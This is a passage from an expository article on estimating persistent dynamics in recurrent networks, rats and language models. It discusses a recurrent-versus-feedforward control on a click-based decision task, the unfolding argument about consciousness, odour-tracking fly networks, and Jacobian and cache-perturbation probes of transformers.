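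In one version of the task, clicks continued until the end of the trial, and in the other, a silent delay separated the clicks from the network's response. The designs in the first set of networks performed almost equally well within each version, scoring 94.3% to 94.9% accuracy with continuous clicks and 92.6% to 93.2% with the delay.

A network's commitment time was the first time bin in which it gave one choice a probability above 90% and never favoured the other choice again. Thornhill reduced the activity to eight dimensions, as in the rats, and compared the dominant eigenvalue in the eight bins before this time with that in the eight bins starting from it. The rise was larger in the recurrent networks:

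| Comparison | Continuous clicks | Clicks, then a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks, each aligned to its own commitment time | p = 0.013 | p = 0.00013 |
| The same, aligned to one commitment time for all networks | p = 0.21 | p = 0.0026 |
| Recurrent designs whose median rise exceeded that of every feedforward design | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first two rows are for the first set of networks. The second set gave the same pattern, including the failure with continuous clicks and a common commitment time (p = 0.13).

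The difference in eigenvalues between the recurrent and feedforward networks disappeared when Thornhill used the same commitment time for every network, which weakens the result for continuous clicks. That common time came from an ideal observer, a calculation of when the clicks themselves justified a decision. When each network has its own commitment time, the two kinds of network may commit at different points in the trial, and their eigenvalues could differ because of the clicks around those points. The difference may therefore depend more on when the networks commit than on what happens inside them afterwards.

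The p-values also depend on networks of the same design being independent, but the 18 recurrent networks represent only three designs. A more cautious test compares the designs themselves. With the delay, the median rises were +0.008 to +0.116 for the three recurrent designs and −0.017 to +0.003 for the three feedforward ones. The recurrent designs could take any of 20 sets of three ranks among the six, so they would take the top three by chance 1 time in 20. That is the strongest result possible with these six designs, and the closest recurrent and feedforward medians differed by only 0.005.

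With continuous clicks, only the LSTM ranked above all the feedforward designs. The convolutional network's eigenvalue rose by 0.044, more than that of the GRU or the simple recurrent network. The convolutional network has no loops, so its true eigenvalues are zero before and after commitment, and the entire rise is an error of the method. This error is almost three times the rise of 0.016 in the rats, so a rise as small as theirs while clicks are still arriving is not enough to show that recurrent connections are responsible.

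The results with the delay are more convincing, because they held under both alignments and separated all the designs. A recurrent network has to hold its choice in its own activity during the silence, but the feedforward networks don't need to, because they still have the clicks in their input window. This suggests changing the rat experiment so that the clicks stop well before the animal can respond. Persistent activity would then be easier to attribute to the brain than when new clicks keep arriving.

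Thornhill fixed the task, the designs and the main measure before calculating any eigenvalues. The evidence for this is file hashes with local timestamps, which are less secure than registration with an outside body. Thornhill also planned a statistical model with a separate effect for each design, but compared medians instead.

### The unfolding argument

The control is also a response to a debate about theories of consciousness. Some theories tie conscious experience to recurrent processing or to a system's internal causal structure. Doerig and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, point out that for any recurrent network there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The two networks would behave identically, including in any reports about themselves, so no behavioural test could show that only one of them was conscious.

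"Unfolding" means replacing the loop with more stages. Take a recurrent unit with a gain of 0.9 that adds up the inputs of a ten-step trial. Its final activity is

x(10) = u(9) + 0.9 u(8) + 0.81 u(7) + … + 0.9⁹ u(0)

A chain of ten stages can store the ten inputs and add them with the same weights, so its output matches the recurrent unit's on every ten-step trial. Their eigenvalues still differ, since the recurrent unit has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and the chain's are all zero. The match ends at the eleventh step, when the recurrent unit still gives the first input a weight of 0.35 but the chain would need another stage to store it.

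Thornhill concludes that theories about internal dynamics need tests of those dynamics, which measurements like the eigenvalue can provide. The control supports this for the delayed task, where networks with almost equal accuracy had different eigenvalue changes. But networks with equal accuracy can still make different choices. If two networks are each right on 94.5% of trials and make their errors independently, they disagree on about 10% of trials. A closer test would be to train feedforward networks to copy the choices of a particular recurrent network, including its mistakes.

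Even an exact feedforward copy of a recurrent network might not differ from it on this measure. One can make such a copy by giving each time step its own layer, so that layer 5 computes what the recurrent network would compute at step 5. If a researcher records layer 1 at step 1, layer 2 at step 2 and so on, the data match the recurrent network's activity, and N4SID would return the same A for both. Recording all the layers at every step would instead show a signal moving along a chain. Whether the method can detect the difference therefore depends on which units make up the state, and a researcher who already knows how to choose them may already know the wiring.

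These results don't show whether a brain or a language model has experiences. Thornhill doesn't claim that they do, and says that a rat need not be aware of an estimated commitment. Conscious access, in which information becomes available for report and flexible control of behaviour, would require more than a choice that no longer changes, and whether there is also experience is a further question. Someone who believes that consciousness requires persistent recurrent activity would still need evidence for that theory. Even with that evidence, the language-model results wouldn't settle whether the models are conscious, because the test on generated text could have missed such activity.

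### Networks that track an odour

Linear system identification can also help explain why some networks perform better than others. Huang and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks to control simulated flies that search for the source of an odour in turbulent wind. At each step, the fly senses only the wind direction and the odour at its location. Because the odour arrives in patches, the fly may have to remember earlier encounters as well as respond to new ones.

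Huang and colleagues compared the five best networks, which found the odour source in 20% to 65% of 200 attempts, with five that never found it. InputDSA showed that the successful networks had input operators that were similar to each other and clearly different from those of the failed networks. The internal operators did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the successful networks, the input also acted strongly on more dimensions of the state. They infer that tracking an odour depends heavily on responding quickly to wind and smell.

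By the end of training, the successful networks responded to input more consistently, while the responses of the unsuccessful ones had become more varied. DMDc gave a similar pattern for the input operators, so this part of the result doesn't depend on subspace identification alone.

But these networks help determine their own input. A fly that turns the wrong way smells little or nothing, so the odour signal varies too little for its effect to be estimated. Failed networks might seem to respond in fewer dimensions because they rarely encountered the odour. Their differences could also come from where their flies ended up. The simplest check would be to record the sensory input of one successful fly and feed it to all 15 networks, ignoring their steering outputs. Every network would then receive the same exogenous input, and differences between the fitted operators would be much easier to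 interpret.

### Testing the networks directly

Researchers who have a network's weights don't have to estimate its internal dynamics from recorded activity. If the network computes its next state as f(x, u), they can calculate how that state responds to a small change in the present state or the input:

δx(t+1) ≈ J_x δx(t) + J_u δu(t)

The Jacobians J_x and J_u are matrices of partial derivatives that take the place of A and B for one particular state and input. For example, if x(t+1) = 0.9 tanh(x(t)) + u(t), then J_x is 0.9 when x is 0 but only 0.38 when x is 1. A linear fit would give a single value between these that depends on which states occurred most often. The Jacobian also isn't biased when the network's output affects its later input, because it is computed from the network's equations and not from correlations in the data.

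For the odour-tracking networks, this would show how strongly each one can respond to a smell, even if it rarely encountered one. For the recurrent networks in Thornhill's control, it would show whether activity really becomes more persistent at commitment. Multiplying the Jacobians for several steps shows how a disturbance develops over those steps.

In a transformer that reads a fixed text, the Jacobian from the hidden state at one position to that at the next position in the same layer is exactly zero, because no path connects them. The linear regression still gave the past state an autonomous share of about 0.3. This is probably the clearest example in these data of one state predicting another without influencing it.

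*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden) uses a related method that turns the model's whole calculation for a given text into a linear system. This system reproduces the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ and requires no additional training. But a linear map that reproduces one output exactly may not predict how the output changes. For example, at x = 3, the function x² equals 3 times x, but a small increase in x raises x² by about six times as much. Measuring persistence requires the response to a change, so the ordinary Jacobian is the better tool.

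Small changes may not be enough to study a decision, because a slight disturbance might leave a model's answer unchanged while a larger one reverses it. A researcher can test larger changes by altering the model's cache, which stores vectors calculated from the hidden states of earlier tokens so that attention can use them at every later position without recomputing them. If the researcher changes some of these vectors and continues with the same tokens as in the unaltered run, any difference in the later hidden states must come from the altered vectors.

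The next step would be to repeat the change while the model generates its own tokens. If the effect then lasts much longer, the generated text is helping to preserve it. Making the same change before and after the model settles on an answer would show whether the answer becomes harder to disturb, which is closer to what commitment means than a rise in an estimated eigenvalue is. The changes would have to be moderate, since unusual vectors could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the decision.

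Such an experiment might show that a single measure of persistence doesn't suit transformers. In the recurrent networks, a disturbance has to persist through each step to have an effect later. In a transformer, the altered vector stays in the cache unchanged, and attention can give it almost no weight for 50 tokens and then weight it heavily again. The effect on the hidden states could therefore disappear and come back, which no decay rate can describe.
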